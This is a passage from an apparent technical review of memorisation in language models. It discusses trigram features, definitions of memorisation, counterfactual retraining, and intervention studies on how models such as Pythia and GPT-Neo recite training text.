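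### Checking a feature against the model's predictions

Bricken and colleagues argue that sensible effects of a feature on the output must reflect the model, because the dictionary's training doesn't use the model's predictions. In a network with shuffled weights, a feature that fired after "COVID-" would have essentially random logit weights. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, "19" would have the highest weight by chance about once in 50,000 tries. A high logit weight for "19" is therefore strong evidence that the feature reflects more than the frequency of "COVID-".

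In a broader test of logit weights, a language model used explanations of the features' activations to guess which tokens each feature would promote. It was right 74% of the time, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for random guessing.

However, a feature with sensible logit weights may still be a combination made by the dictionary. Suppose the MLP has one direction for "the previous token is COVID", which slightly raises the logit for "19", and another for the hyphen, which raises the logits for numbers in general. A dictionary entry for their sum would have a high logit weight for "19", and ablating it would hurt the prediction, even though the model never computed the combination.

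We could check for this by measuring the MLP's contribution, g, to the logit of "19" in four short texts:

g("COVID-") − g("COVID vaccine") − g("flu-") + g("flu vaccine")

Each first word and each second token appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the MLP only adds separate contributions from the two tokens, those contributions cancel and the result should be close to zero. A clearly positive result would suggest that the MLP responds to the combination. Researchers would need to average over many comparison words, but this would take little compute in a one-layer model.

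Comparing dictionaries from different models gives another kind of evidence, and one of Bricken and colleagues' examples is close to a trigram feature. Each of their two models has a feature that fires mainly on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations such as "@pone.0082392", and predicts the full stop that follows. The two features' activations have a correlation of 0.98, but their logit weights across the vocabulary are negatively correlated. The full stop is the only token with a high weight in both. Bricken and colleagues think the other weights are mostly interference from superposition, which does little harm because those tokens are already unlikely after "pone".

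Agreement on when a feature fires is limited evidence, because both models and both dictionaries learned from the same text. Two shuffled models would probably also produce matching features for common tokens. The evidence is stronger when two independently trained models both use the feature to promote the same correct next token.

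## Why a narrow or repetitive corpus makes prediction look like memorisation

Even if the "COVID-19" feature passes all these checks and really belongs to the model, it could reflect an ordinary statistical pattern, since "19" usually follows "COVID-". The question of whether to call this memorisation came up on the discussion forum LessWrong, in the comments under the announcement of Henighan and colleagues' paper on stored training examples.

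### Two meanings of memorisation

Olah, one of the paper's authors, wrote that language models should memorise some things, such as the US constitution, Shakespeare and the Bible. Another commenter wasn't sure that this counts as memorisation. Many documents quote the same Bible verse, so a new document has a real chance of containing it too, and a model that can predict the verse has learned something true about text. The commenter compared this to learning bigrams and trigrams, which are also, in a sense, very short memorised strings.

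On this view, a model memorises when it learns the ways its training data happen to differ from the distribution they came from. For example, it might learn a string that appears in one training document but has almost no chance of appearing in a new one. The commenter also suggested testing for memorisation by checking whether the model's loss is much lower on the training data than on new data from the same distribution.

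Olah agreed that the verse is a real property of the data. When a model produces long quotes verbatim once it has the beginning, he calls this "memorisation", as a more neutral word than "overfitting". The simplest mechanism he imagines is a feature that activates when the preceding N tokens match a particular pattern and then predicts one specific next token. Unlike a normal feature, it requires an exact match.

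Olah and the commenter hardly disagree about the facts, but the commenter defines memorisation by the data and Olah defines it by what the model does. A licence header that a model can recite is therefore memorised in Olah's sense but not in the commenter's. Olah was talking about long quotes, but the mechanism he described also fits a trigram feature when N = 2.

The definition based on data relies heavily on the idea of a distribution, a weakness the commenter partly acknowledged. Olah's example was spam written to rank highly in search engines, which models memorise because it is repeated so often. One might want to call that overfitting, even though the spam belongs to the distribution of web pages, because it arguably doesn't belong to the distribution of things people write for other people to read.

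Someone else in the thread raised a similar problem with the toy networks that store training examples. When there are few examples, treating each one as its own feature explains the data as well as the true features do, and uses fewer features. To call this solution memorisation, we have to assume which process produced the data. Olah replied that the true features did predict new examples better in this experiment. That settles the question for the toy network, because its designers chose the process, but we can't check the true process that produced the Pile.

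### Three models with the same output

Outputs don't settle the question either, as a made-up example shows. Suppose three models are trained on a corpus that contains "COVID-" 1,000 times, with "19" as the next token in 980 cases and "related" in the other 20.

The counting model stores how often each token followed each pair of tokens. The generalising model has learned that people sometimes name a disease after the year it appeared, and that COVID appeared in 2019. It has also learned how often people write "COVID-related". The reciting model has a detector for "COVID-" that gives "19" a probability of 99.99% and "related" 0.01%.

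| Test | Counting | Generalising | Reciting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top prediction after "COVID-" | "19" | "19" | "19" |
| Accuracy on held-out text | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Average loss on held-out text | 0.14 bits | 0.14 bits | 0.27 bits |
| Name of a new disease from 2031, plus a hyphen | No stored answer | "31" | No stored answer |

The held-out text, which the researchers keep out of training, contains "COVID-" with the same mix of continuations as the training text, so the two models are equally accurate on it. The reciting model has a higher loss only because it gives too little probability to "related", which comes next in 2% of cases. If "19" came next every time, a probability near 1 would be correct, and the counting model would assign it too.

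The same thing happens with licence headers. If 1% of source files carry the same header and researchers hold out 10,000 files at random, about 100 of those will carry it too. The model should do as well on the held-out headers as on the ones it trained on, whatever mechanism it uses. Removing duplicate files doesn't help much, because files that share the header have different code below it.

Only the last row of the table, which changes the prompt, separates the generalising model from the other two. With a licence, we could replace one token, such as "PARTICULAR" with "SPECIFIC", and see whether the model still predicts "PURPOSE". If it does, the prediction doesn't depend on an exact match at that position. It might still depend on an exact match with "FITNESS FOR A", so we would have to change each token in turn. A drop in probability is also ambiguous, because the model's predictions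 may be less confident in unusual text like the edited phrase. Making similar edits to legal phrases that aren't in the training data would show how much of the drop to expect without memorisation.

### Features that reflect their corpus

According to Bricken and colleagues, one use of a good set of features is to show that a network has learned certain properties of its data. Their "pone" feature for PLOS ONE citations is a good example. It fires on about 0.02% of tokens. If that rate held throughout training, the model's 100 billion training tokens included roughly 20 million of this kind.

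Most people never write "pone" followed by a full stop, which is part of one journal's citation code. A feature for this sequence suggests that the Pile contains a great many scientific papers with their citations left in machine-readable form. The pattern holds in any held-out part of the Pile but is useless for predicting novels or conversation, so whether the model has learned a regularity or memorised a quirk depends on which text we test it on.

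The effect should be stronger when the whole corpus belongs to one genre. Researchers often train very small models on collections of simple children's stories, such as TinyStories and SimpleStories. In these stories, "Once upon a" is nearly always followed by "time", and many may open with almost the same sentence. A dictionary trained on such a model could easily contain a chain of features for the opening, like the chain for the licence phrase. But the opening is part of what makes the text a children's story, so a model that didn't reproduce it would be worse at modelling the genre.

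A repetitive corpus also makes copying hard to measure. One natural method is to check what share of the runs of, say, eight words in the model's output also occur in the training data. A share of 30% would look like heavy copying if the corpus were broad, but it may mean little if the corpus is made up of formulaic stories. A story held out of training might share 28% of its eight-word runs with the training data, which would leave only the difference of two percentage points to explain.

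The comparison can also hide copying. If the held-out stories are near-copies of training stories, they will overlap heavily with the training data, and a model that copies freely will look normal next to them. Researchers need to check the corpus for near-duplicates before trusting the baseline.

### Counting copies in the corpus

A more direct approach is to count how often the passage occurs in the training data. Carlini and colleagues did this in 2022 for the GPT-Neo models, which were also trained on the Pile and range from 125 million to 6 billion parameters. Models of every size had memorised some of the same passages, most of which were either unconventional text, such as snippets of code, or heavily duplicated text, such as open-source licences. The licence features in the one-layer model fit this pattern, although even the smallest GPT-Neo is far larger than that model.

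To find out how much of this was just good prediction, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on a different collection of web text. On a sample weighted towards repeated passages, GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages correctly, compared with 40% for the GPT-Neo model of similar size. The passages GPT-2 completed were mostly number sequences, repetitions of a few tokens and common phrases. Larger GPT-Neo models also completed many more passages than smaller ones, while larger GPT-2 models hardly improved.

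This is strong evidence that most of the 40% depends on having trained on the Pile, but much weaker evidence about licences in particular. A baseline model can show that a passage is predictable only if it hasn't seen that passage, and GPT-2 may well have seen popular licences, which appear all over the web. If so, it would complete them correctly and they would be counted as text that any model can predict.

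Repetition counts alone can also mislead. Carlini and colleagues ran a similar test on T5, a family of models that fill in deleted tokens instead of continuing a text. Sequences that occurred 138 to 158 times were memorised more often than sequences that occurred 159 to 196 times, although repetition usually increases memorisation. Most of the sequences in the first group consisted mainly of white space, which is easy to predict. The rare passages that the 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model could complete also tended to be easy to predict. It failed on some passages with thousands of copies, but often only because it got an unimportant character wrong.

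Prashanth and colleagues (2024) divide memorised text into recitation, reconstruction and recollection. Recitation covers text with many copies in the corpus, such as a licence. Reconstruction covers text that follows an obvious pattern, such as a run of white space or a number sequence, which a model can continue without having stored it. Recollection covers text that is neither common nor predictable. If a model could complete a phone number that occurs once in its training data, that would be recollection, and it would count as memorisation under any definition.

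The licence features clearly fall under recitation, but these categories sort passages by how they occur in the corpus, not by the mechanism the model uses to complete them. A model could complete a much-copied licence with a chain of exact-match features, or with general features for legal English plus a few specific ones, and both would count as recitation.

Counts of memorised outputs should also include those that match a different continuation of the prompt in the corpus. For passages with 100 copies, Carlini and colleagues found that 15.8% of the model's outputs matched the expected continuation. When they searched the entire training set for the prompt followed by the model's output, they found matches for 32.6%. Checking only the expected continuation therefore missed about half of the verbatim outputs in this group, because the model had continued those prompts as another document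 does.

### How long a match has to be

A long correct completion is strong evidence that a model has memorised a text only when the text is hard to predict. Suppose a model that has never seen a passage guesses each token correctly with probability q, independently of the others. It then gets 50 tokens in a row right with probability q⁵⁰. If q is 0.6, a guess for original prose, that probability is less than one in 100 billion. If q is 0.99, a guess for formulaic text, it is about 61%, so 50 correct tokens are very little evidence of memorisation.

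Larger models have since provided much clearer examples of memorisation. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a research summary from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B can generate nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel from little more than the opening chapter heading, which general knowledge of fantasy novels could not produce. Language models can therefore store long texts, but it is harder to tell whether they have memorised the short or formulaic strings that the features in the one-layer model respond to.

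One way around the problem is to use text with no regularities. Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*, repeatedly trained models on random strings to separate memorisation from other effects, such as learning from the current context. As with the random bits in the earlier transformer experiments, a model can beat chance on such a string only by storing some of it, at least until the string starts to repeat. But we can't use random strings to decide how to classify the licence, where storage and regularity are mixed.

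### How much n-gram statistics explain

In 2024, Timothy Nguyen studied how much of a language model's behaviour n-gram statistics could explain, beyond examples like "COVID-19". He built prediction rules from n-gram counts in the model's training corpus. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) reports that such rules could match the model's top prediction for up to 68–79% of tokens, depending on the dataset and on how the best rule was chosen.

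That figure is high, but the rule could be different for each token. With many candidate rules, one will sometimes match the model's answer by chance. The result shows that some n-gram rule usually gives the model's answer, but it doesn't show that the model uses that rule.

Michaelov and colleagues tested more than 1,400 saved versions of models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on words in natural sentences. They left out any sentence that occurred in the models' training data. For each word, they calculated its frequency, its probability given up to four preceding words, and how similar its meaning was to the rest of the sentence. If a run of words never occurred in the corpus, they used a shorter run. Together, these simple measures explained up to 98% of the variation in the log-probabilities that the models gave to the words.

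Since the sentences were new, the models can't have memorised them whole. The training data could still have contained many of their fragments, and the statistics of short fragments apparently account for much of the models' prediction. This makes the commenter's side of the LessWrong argument more plausible for trigram features. If most prediction closely follows n-gram statistics, a feature that supplies the third token of a common trigram is ordinary.

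The study by Michaelov and colleagues doesn't cover the two main examples. It used only sentences with no capitalised words after the first, which excludes both "COVID-19" and a licence phrase in capitals. Its longest n-grams were five words, shorter than the licence phrase. A correlation with n-gram probabilities also doesn't show how a model computes its predictions.

They also found that models' predictions are closest to plain word frequencies early in training, then to bigrams, then to trigrams and longer n-grams. The same order appears in transformers and in two other kinds of language model. There is no obvious point in this progression where predicting from statistics becomes memorisation.

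Predicting from n-gram counts and memorising text become the same thing as n grows. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion different pairs, so a corpus of 100 billion tokens contains 40 examples per pair on average. It allows 125 trillion triples, more than a thousand times the number of tokens in the corpus. Real text uses only a small fraction of those triples, and common ones occur very often, but most 50-token runs in varied text occur only once. A complete table of 50-token counts is therefore close to a copy of the corpus. A model that predicts "19" from the last two tokens and one that recites a page from the last fifty can be doing the same kind of lookup with different values of n.

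### Training again without the passage

Another definition avoids the question of what the true distribution is. The counterfactual memorisation of a document x is roughly how much worse a model predicts x if x is removed from its training data:

mem(x) = E[loss on x, trained without x] − E[loss on x, trained with x]

E stands for an average over many models, each trained on a different random sample of documents. If x is a list of random identification codes, no other document helps to predict it, so the difference should be large. If x is the word "the" repeated many times, a model trained without x will predict it almost as well as one trained with it, so the difference should be small.

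Repetition causes trouble here too. Take a very simple model that estimates the probability of a continuation as

p = (n + 0.001) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of times the continuation has followed its prefix in training, and nothing else has ever followed it. With no examples, the model falls back on a guess of one in a thousand. The loss is −log₂ p.

| Copies in the corpus | Loss after training | Increase if one copy is removed | Increase if all copies are removed |
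|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 bits | 9.0 bits | 9.0 bits |
| 10 | 0.14 bits | 0.014 bits | 9.8 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.0014 bits | 0.000001 bits | 10.0 bits |

When a corpus contains a thousand copies of a text, removing one makes essentially no difference to the model's predictions, so no single copy counts as memorised. Yet the model can predict the continuation only because the text was in its training data, as the last column shows. A licence header is repeated in this way, so measuring its counterfactual memorisation usefully would require removing every file that contains it.

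A participant in the LessWrong thread proposed this extension and pointed out that we could keep widening what we remove, from every document that contains a particular quotation, to every document with a close paraphrase, and eventually to every document about frogs. If the model then gets worse at predicting text about frogs, we would say it had lost general knowledge rather than a memory. The participant suggested looking at the rule that selects the documents. The model had memorised the text if a very simple rule, such as "contains this string", is enough to destroy the prediction, and was generalising if the rule has to be complicated. We also have to limit how much we remove, because "delete every document but one" is a simple rule too.

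By this standard, both "COVID-19" and the licence phrase probably count as memorised, since removing the documents that contain either exact string should badly damage the model's prediction of it. "COVID-19" would be a less clear case if the model could work out the number from other text about a disease that appeared in 2019, but a one-layer model seems unlikely to do that. The definition is reasonable, but under it most names, dates and idioms that a model learns also count as memorised.

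Carlini and colleagues rejected counterfactual memorisation for their own study because it requires training hundreds or thousands of models. They did make a similar comparison at the level of a whole corpus, between 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on a web corpus with and without its duplicates. Removing repeated 50-token strings reduced the share of sequences memorised from 3.6% to 1.2% among those with fewer than 35 copies in the original corpus. It made no difference for sequences with more than about 100 copies, and the researchers suspect that the removal had missed many near-duplicates.

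Retraining takes much less compute with a one-layer model, and another suggestion from the thread would make the experiment cleaner. We could keep the licence in the training text but skip the weight updates for its tokens, instead of deleting whole files. The model would still receive the licence as input and learn from the text around it, but it would never be trained to predict "PURPOSE" after "PARTICULAR" in that phrase. We could then measure how well it predicts the phrase. Whatever it gets right must come from the rest of the corpus, and the difference between its score and the original model's is how much the original learned from the licence itself.

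## Interventions on memorised passages in small language models

Removing a passage from the training data shows whether a model learned it there, but not how the model recites it. To find that out, researchers change a trained model's prompt, activations or weights and check whether it still recites the passage. Most have studied passages of 50 tokens or more in models with many layers, rather than short phrases in a one-layer model like Anthropic's.

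Features tied to exact prefixes, as in the toy models that store single training examples, could produce a long passage in two ways. One feature could respond to the opening and produce everything that follows, in which case every recited token should depend on the opening. Or a chain of features could each respond to the last few tokens and produce the next one, as the licence features seem to do. The opening should then stop mattering after a few tokens, because each step uses the text just recited as its prefix. Either way, removing the features for one passage should do little harm to the model's predictions on other text.

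### Adding new passages to Pythia

In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) took saved versions of Pythia models and continued training two copies of each on the original data. The treatment model also received new passages at a controlled rate, and the control model did not. The passages were 100 texts of 256 tokens, published after the Pile was collected, and versions of those texts with the tokens shuffled.

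A single exposure had little effect. After one exposure in a batch of 128 sequences, the 6.9-billion-parameter model could recite about 12 tokens of a normal passage and 5 of a shuffled one. With more repetitions, the models usually recited more of the normal passages than of the shuffled ones. This is slight evidence against explaining the recitation by exact-match features, which shouldn't need the text to make sense. But shuffled tokens start with much lower probabilities, so a feature would have to raise those probabilities further.

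To see which recited tokens depend on the prompt, Huang and colleagues gave a 160-million-parameter treatment model the openings of 50 passages. For each passage, they replaced the residual vector at one prompt position and one layer with the vector from a random piece of text, and repeated this for every position and layer. If the model still produced the same token, that token didn't depend on the replaced vector.

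Some recited tokens changed, while others stayed the same under every replacement. Tokens later in the recitation were less likely to depend on the prompt. Many dependencies followed syntax, such as a direct object depending on its verb or a closing bracket on the opening one. In passages without clear structure, tokens depended on more of the prompt, mainly on its rarer tokens. No single prompt vector encoded the whole passage. Most dependencies involved the middle layers, so Huang and colleagues conclude that the model stores the passage in abstract states spread over many positions.

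This is good evidence against one feature that recognises the opening and supplies the rest. It is less informative about a chain, which would also stop depending on the prompt as the recitation continued. The method may miss some dependencies because it replaces one vector at a time. If two prompt positions both carried the name of a book, the model could still identify the passage from one after the other was replaced.

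In a second experiment, the researchers copied activations from the treatment model into the control model, using about 2,000 tokens from 120 recited passages. The control model had never seen the passages but already predicted about a quarter of these tokens correctly, so the researchers excluded them. For the rest, copying the final-layer vectors made the control model produce the next memorised token 85% of the time, but it almost never produced four memorised tokens in a row. A chain could explain this too, since the control model would have no features for the later steps.

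The more informative part of the experiment compares the two models' weights. For each MLP layer, the researchers calculated

R = (p_in − p_none) / (p_out − p_none)

Each p is how often the control model produces the next memorised token. For p_out, it receives the output of the treatment model's MLP. For p_in, it receives only the input to that MLP, which it processes with its own weights. For p_none, it receives neither, but still receives the treatment model's other activations entering that layer. If p_out, p_in and p_none were 60%, 40% and 10%, R would be 0.6, meaning that the control model's own MLP would account for 60% of the effect.

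R was above 0.5 in most MLP layers, and a similar calculation gave the same result for most attention layers. It fell to about 0.3 in the MLPs of layers 1 and 3 and the attention blocks of layers 1 and 4, which probably hold some of the stored information. R wasn't close to zero in any layer. It should be close to zero in a layer if the MLP there recognised the passage with a feature it had learned from that passage, because the control model's weights wouldn't contain the feature.

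I think this is the most serious problem for the one-feature-per-prefix picture, at least in Pythia.

However, the models learned these passages late in training, from a few dozen repetitions, when they already had general features to build on. A model might develop more components specific to a licence that appears thousands of times from the start of training.

### Rare tokens far back in the prompt

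Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, studied passages that GPT-Neo 125M, a 12-layer model, had memorised in ordinary training. They found 442 paragraphs of the Pile for which the model, given a 50-token prompt, could produce the next 50 tokens exactly. They then replaced each prompt token in turn with a random one.

A few distinctive tokens often had a large effect. In one paragraph, replacing the word "email" cut the number of correct tokens before the first mistake by 45, although "email" was about 20 tokens before the end of the prompt. A feature that checks only the last three or four tokens couldn't produce this result, because those tokens hadn't changed. On average, though, replacing one token disrupted the model's continuations of memorised paragraphs less than its continuations of other paragraphs. A detector that required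 all 50 prompt tokens would fail after any replacement.

Counting tokens up to the first mistake can also exaggerate the damage. In a newsletter sign-up text from *The Nation*, the altered prompt made the model write "03" instead of "three actions", but it then recited the rest of the memorised passage. By the researchers' measure, the match ended at the first token, although the model had clearly not lost the passage.

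One attention head, the third in the second layer, stood out in the analysis of gradients, which measure how much a small change to each part of the model would affect its predictions. This head attends mostly to rare tokens, and its attention has a correlation of −0.97 with how common a token is in the corpus. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may identify a paragraph by its set of rare words and use them to look up the continuation. This would be more flexible than matching an exact prefix, since it would ignore common words and perhaps word order.

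The evidence for that idea is fairly weak. A head that attends to rare words would help predict any text, and Huang and colleagues note that transformers show this behaviour on sequences they haven't memorised. When Stoehr and colleagues swapped activations between prompts instead of measuring gradients, the results pointed to other components.

They also tried to make the model forget the paragraphs. Updating only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients worked at least as well as updating all of them, while updating a random 0.1% failed. Huang and colleagues later repeated the procedure and tested each passage with about 1,000 altered prompts, which started or ended at different points or replaced words with similar ones. The longest exact match rose from 23 tokens with the original prompt to 36 with shifted prompts and 34 when words were replaced. Since the model could still reproduce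 more of the text than the original prompt showed, the earlier result may not mean that a small set of weights stores it.

Those figures are the best results from many prompts, so some increase was likely anyway. Still, the update had mainly blocked one way of producing the passage. A feature tied to an exact prefix wouldn't respond to a synonym, so the model must have other ways of producing at least some of these passages.

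### A German neuron that gates trigrams

A distant token can also matter because it shows what language the text is in. In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) found a neuron that is active on German text in the fourth layer of Pythia-70M, a small multi-layer model. Later neurons complete common German n-grams, many of them only when the German neuron is active.

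The researchers tested this on speeches from the European Parliament, fixing the neuron at its average value for English text. The model's loss on German text rose by more than 10%. They also selected 189 trigrams that depended strongly on the neuron, and the loss on these more than doubled.

To find out how the neuron helps, they separated its direct and indirect effects. The direct effect is what the neuron's own output adds to the logits when every later component is held at its normal activity. The indirect effect is what happens when later layers receive the altered signal but the neuron's direct contribution stays in place. The direct effect favoured common German tokens in general. For the selected trigrams, most of the damage was indirect, so the later neurons must have been using the German neuron's output.

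In a simple example, each of two prefix tokens adds 1 to a trigram neuron's input, the German neuron adds another 1, and the bias subtracts 2.5. The neuron outputs the total if it is positive, so it outputs 0.5 when the prefix occurs in German text and 0 when it occurs in English. An unrelated English phrase might add 1.6 by accident because its features overlap with those for the German prefix. If the trigram neuron didn't use the German neuron and had a bias of −1.5, this phrase would make it fire weakly, but the bias of −2.5 keeps it off. Quirke and colleagues suspect that the model learns this arrangement to reduce errors from superposition, but they don't test it.

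The model learned the trigrams and the German neuron at about the same time, around the tenth saved checkpoint. Oddly, its trigram predictions hardly depended on the neuron at first, then gradually came to depend on it over the rest of training, even though the predictions barely improved.

Here the prediction depends on more than the two-token prefix, and no single component makes it. Individual n-grams also don't correspond to individual later neurons, but are spread across them. This qualifies the idea of a trigram feature more than it refutes it, because the combined activity of those neurons could still form a direction for one trigram, with "the text is German" as a third condition. Quirke and colleagues also chose trigrams for which the neuron mattered, so they make no claim about n-grams in general.

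### Starting and continuing a recitation

In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) looked for the connections in GPT-Neo 125M that start a recitation and those that keep it going. They began with 4,047 Wikipedia passages that the model could complete exactly. They shortened each prompt until the model stopped reproducing the memorised text, to find the point where one more token would decide whether it recited the passage.

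They then compared pairs of prompts. To study how the model continues a recitation, they gave it the shortened prompt followed by either the memorised token or the token the model preferred. In one pair, the first prompt ended in "is a Pakistani field", which the memorised text continues with "hockey", and the second ended in "is a Pakistani politician". To study how a recitation starts, they paired the shortened prompt with a similar passage that the model hadn't memorised but for which it predicted the memorised token.

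In each case they searched for the smallest set of connections between attention heads and MLPs that accounted for at least 85% of the difference between the two prompts. Starting a recitation took 141 connections, or 0.43% of the total. Continuing one took only 14. Swapping activations along the 141 connections also stopped the model from continuing a recitation, cutting its accuracy on the memorised token from 97% to 13%. The 14 connections had a much weaker effect on whether a recitation started.

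The 14-connection result has a simpler explanation than a circuit for memory. The prompts in each pair differ only in their last token, so swapping activations may just give later layers the information that the last word was "politician", in which case no model would predict "hockey". A model can also predict "hockey" after "field" in a sentence about a Pakistani athlete without having memorised a particular biography. Lasy and colleagues were also sceptical of such a small circuit. When they set activations to zero or to an average instead of swapping them, the model almost never predicted either of the two tokens being compared.

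Swapping along the same 141 connections also reduced accuracy on the memorised token for other kinds of text, from 78% to 9% for code from GitHub and from 91% to 5% for web pages. Restoring a recitation was harder. On web pages, the 14 connections raised accuracy from 5% to 24%, and the 141 connections raised it to 47%.

Connections that affect biographies, code and web pages can't be specific to one passage, but some of the features they carry could be, because each connection carries the combined output of a whole head or MLP, which could include thousands of features. Lasy and colleagues suggest that a small trigger circuit controls when the model recites, while the stored text is spread more widely through the model. Their experiment is consistent with this, but it doesn't examine how the text is stored.

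### Removing many memories at once

If each memorised passage has its own feature, the weights that compute that feature should affect that passage and little else. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* describes a relevant result from earlier work.

This 2025 paper describes tests by Chang and colleagues (2024), who located neurons that contributed to one memorised sequence but found that removing them often damaged the model's memory of other sequences too. We would expect this if passages share neurons through superposition. The result is evidence against each passage having its own neuron, though each could still have its own direction.

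*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* separates weight directions instead of neurons. The researchers split the MLP weight matrices of OLMo-2, an open language model, into components and ranked them by curvature, meaning how sharply the model's loss would change if each component changed. They estimated a component's curvature as λ_i μ_j, where μ_j measures how strongly typical text activates the component's input direction and λ_i measures how strongly the loss responds to its output direction.

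Earlier work had linked memorised examples to high curvature, but here the low-curvature components turned out to be the ones used for recitation. Averaging over many texts explains why. Suppose each of 1,000 memorised passages has a curvature of 100 in its own direction and zero in the others. Averaged over the 1,000 passages, the curvature in each of those directions is only 0.1. A direction used by every passage, with a curvature of just 1, has an average of 1 and ranks higher. (These numbers are made up.)

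The researchers then removed low-curvature components from three layers of the 7-billion-parameter model. Exact recitation of memorised training passages fell from 99.9% to 3.4%, and recitation of famous historical quotes, which they hadn't used to tune the edit, fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The model's perplexity on other text, a measure of how uncertain its predictions are, rose from 19.0 to 22.8. Other abilities suffered by different amounts:

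| Task | Performance kept after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions without a source | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

This result fits the idea of features for single passages better than most of the other results, because it shows that recitation relies on directions that most text hardly uses. However, arithmetic and rare facts rely on some of the same directions, so those directions aren't reserved for memorised passages. In one arithmetic problem, the edited model reproduced the original model's reasoning word for word but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The edit also removes many directions at once, so it can't show whether any one of them belongs to a single passage.

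Common facts also survived the edit much better than rare ones. The model kept nearly all of its accuracy on the largest city in each country, but its accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78%. A licence header that appears in a large share of source files might behave like a common fact and rely partly on high-curvature directions.

Removing attention heads can also reduce recitation. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) searched for heads that GPT-2-XL could lose without making worse predictions on Wikipedia text. They removed 729 of its 1,200 heads. The number of passages it could complete exactly from 32 tokens of context fell from 5,540 to 473, while its perplexity on that text improved from 10.1 to 9.2. Removing the same number of heads at random reduced recitation about as much but raised perplexity to 147. Using a different benchmark to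 choose the heads produced a different set, and removing that set also reduced recitation.

Exact matching may exaggerate the drop. If errors were independent, a model that got 92.6% of tokens right would complete only 8.5% of 32-token passages without a mistake, which is the proportion that survived here. The pruned model may therefore still reproduce most of each passage. On memorised text, the gap between its top two logits fell from 7.7 to 3.9, which is still about twice the gap on other text. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro didn't match the memorised passages with other text that was equally predictable, so some of the difference may come from predictability rather than memorisation.

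Exact matching can fail even when the model is unchanged. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) couldn't reproduce 10–20% of the passages that earlier researchers had listed as memorised by Pythia models. They think the likely cause is small numerical differences between computers.

Their own study measures how training on other text affects a memorised passage. The change in a passage's loss from one part of a training update is

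I = −‖Φ‖ ‖u‖ cos(Φ, u)

Here Φ is the gradient of the passage's loss, averaged along the update, and u is the part of the update that comes from some piece of training text. If u points the same way as Φ, it improves the model's prediction of the passage, and if it points the opposite way, it makes the model partly forget the passage. If u is at right angles to Φ, it doesn't change the prediction.

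If memorised passages had their own directions, training on unrelated text should not affect them. Eichin and colleagues found roughly this pattern in Pythia-1B for memorised passages that occur at most five times in the training data. For passages with more copies, updates from other text pointed in the opposite direction on average, so the model kept partly forgetting the passages and needed the repetitions to restore them. This is surprising because heavily repeated text, like the licence, had seemed most likely to have a dedicated feature. The result is based on only 32 passages of each kind and on simulated updates rather than real ones.

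Eichin and colleagues also report removing memorisation from the final model by changing a small set of parameters, mostly in the lower attention and MLP layers. Stoehr and colleagues, using gradients, and Huang and colleagues, comparing weights, also found evidence pointing to lower layers. This agreement makes it more likely that some of the stored information is concentrated there, though no study has traced it to features for single passages.

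### Depth, length and the choice of passages

The one-layer model can't store text in quite the way that Huang and colleagues describe. In Pythia, earlier layers can detect that a phrase needs a direct object, and later layers can use that result to predict a memorised word. In a one-layer model, the MLP has only the token embeddings that attention brings it, so it has to detect the context more directly from the tokens. Features tied to particular tokens should therefore be more common in Anthropic's model than in Pythia, even if both completed the licence equally well.

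Reciting a longer passage can also require information from further back in the text. Two tokens are enough to predict "19" after "COVID-", but many magazines use nearly the same newsletter sign-up text, in which only the magazine's name may differ. To recite the right version, the model has to use a name that could be 40 tokens back, although it can predict most of the words in between from any version. A skip-trigram describes this dependence better than a trigram.

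The random bit sequences that Nguyen and colleagues used are the opposite case, because no bit helps to predict the next unless the model knows which sequence it is in. Telling even 1,000 such sequences apart takes at least 10 bits, so a feature that checked only two or three bits would be useless. Ordinary text probably falls between these cases, since the model needs to know which passage it is in only where similar passages differ.

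These experiments also mostly left out text like the phrase that prompted the idea of memorisation-like features. Stoehr and colleagues removed every paragraph that contained words such as "license", "copyright" or "software", because these were so common among the repeated passages. Eichin and colleagues removed code for a similar reason, and Lasy and colleagues found their circuits in Wikipedia text.

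Even so, depth, length and the choice of passages don't account for all the results. The control model predicted a quarter of the recited tokens without having seen the passages, and altered prompts recovered text that a model had apparently forgotten. Neither would happen if a model used a separate exact-match feature for every token. These results fit better with a model that stores the few tokens it couldn't otherwise predict and predicts the rest from general patterns of language. If the one-layer model works similarly, the licence features may matter most at a few points in the phrase, and ablating them one at a time would show which points those are.

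## Phrase-specific neurons across training and model size

Two surveys from 2023 found no sign that larger models have fewer features for fixed sequences, though neither counted quite the same thing as a trigram feature. We might expect fewer because larger models can also use grammar, topic and facts. Anthropic's model may have such features only because it is so small.

### Neurons that fire on particular sequences

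In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) examined the MLP neurons of OPT, a family of open models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They ran more than 5 million tokens through the models and recorded which neurons had a non-zero output at each position.

To find trigram detectors, Voita and colleagues first selected neurons for which no more than 50 different trigrams accounted for at least 95% of activations. For each neuron, they then kept only the trigrams that activated it at least 95% of the time they appeared, and required those alone to account for 95% of its activations. They applied the same rules to single tokens, with a limit of five instead of 50.

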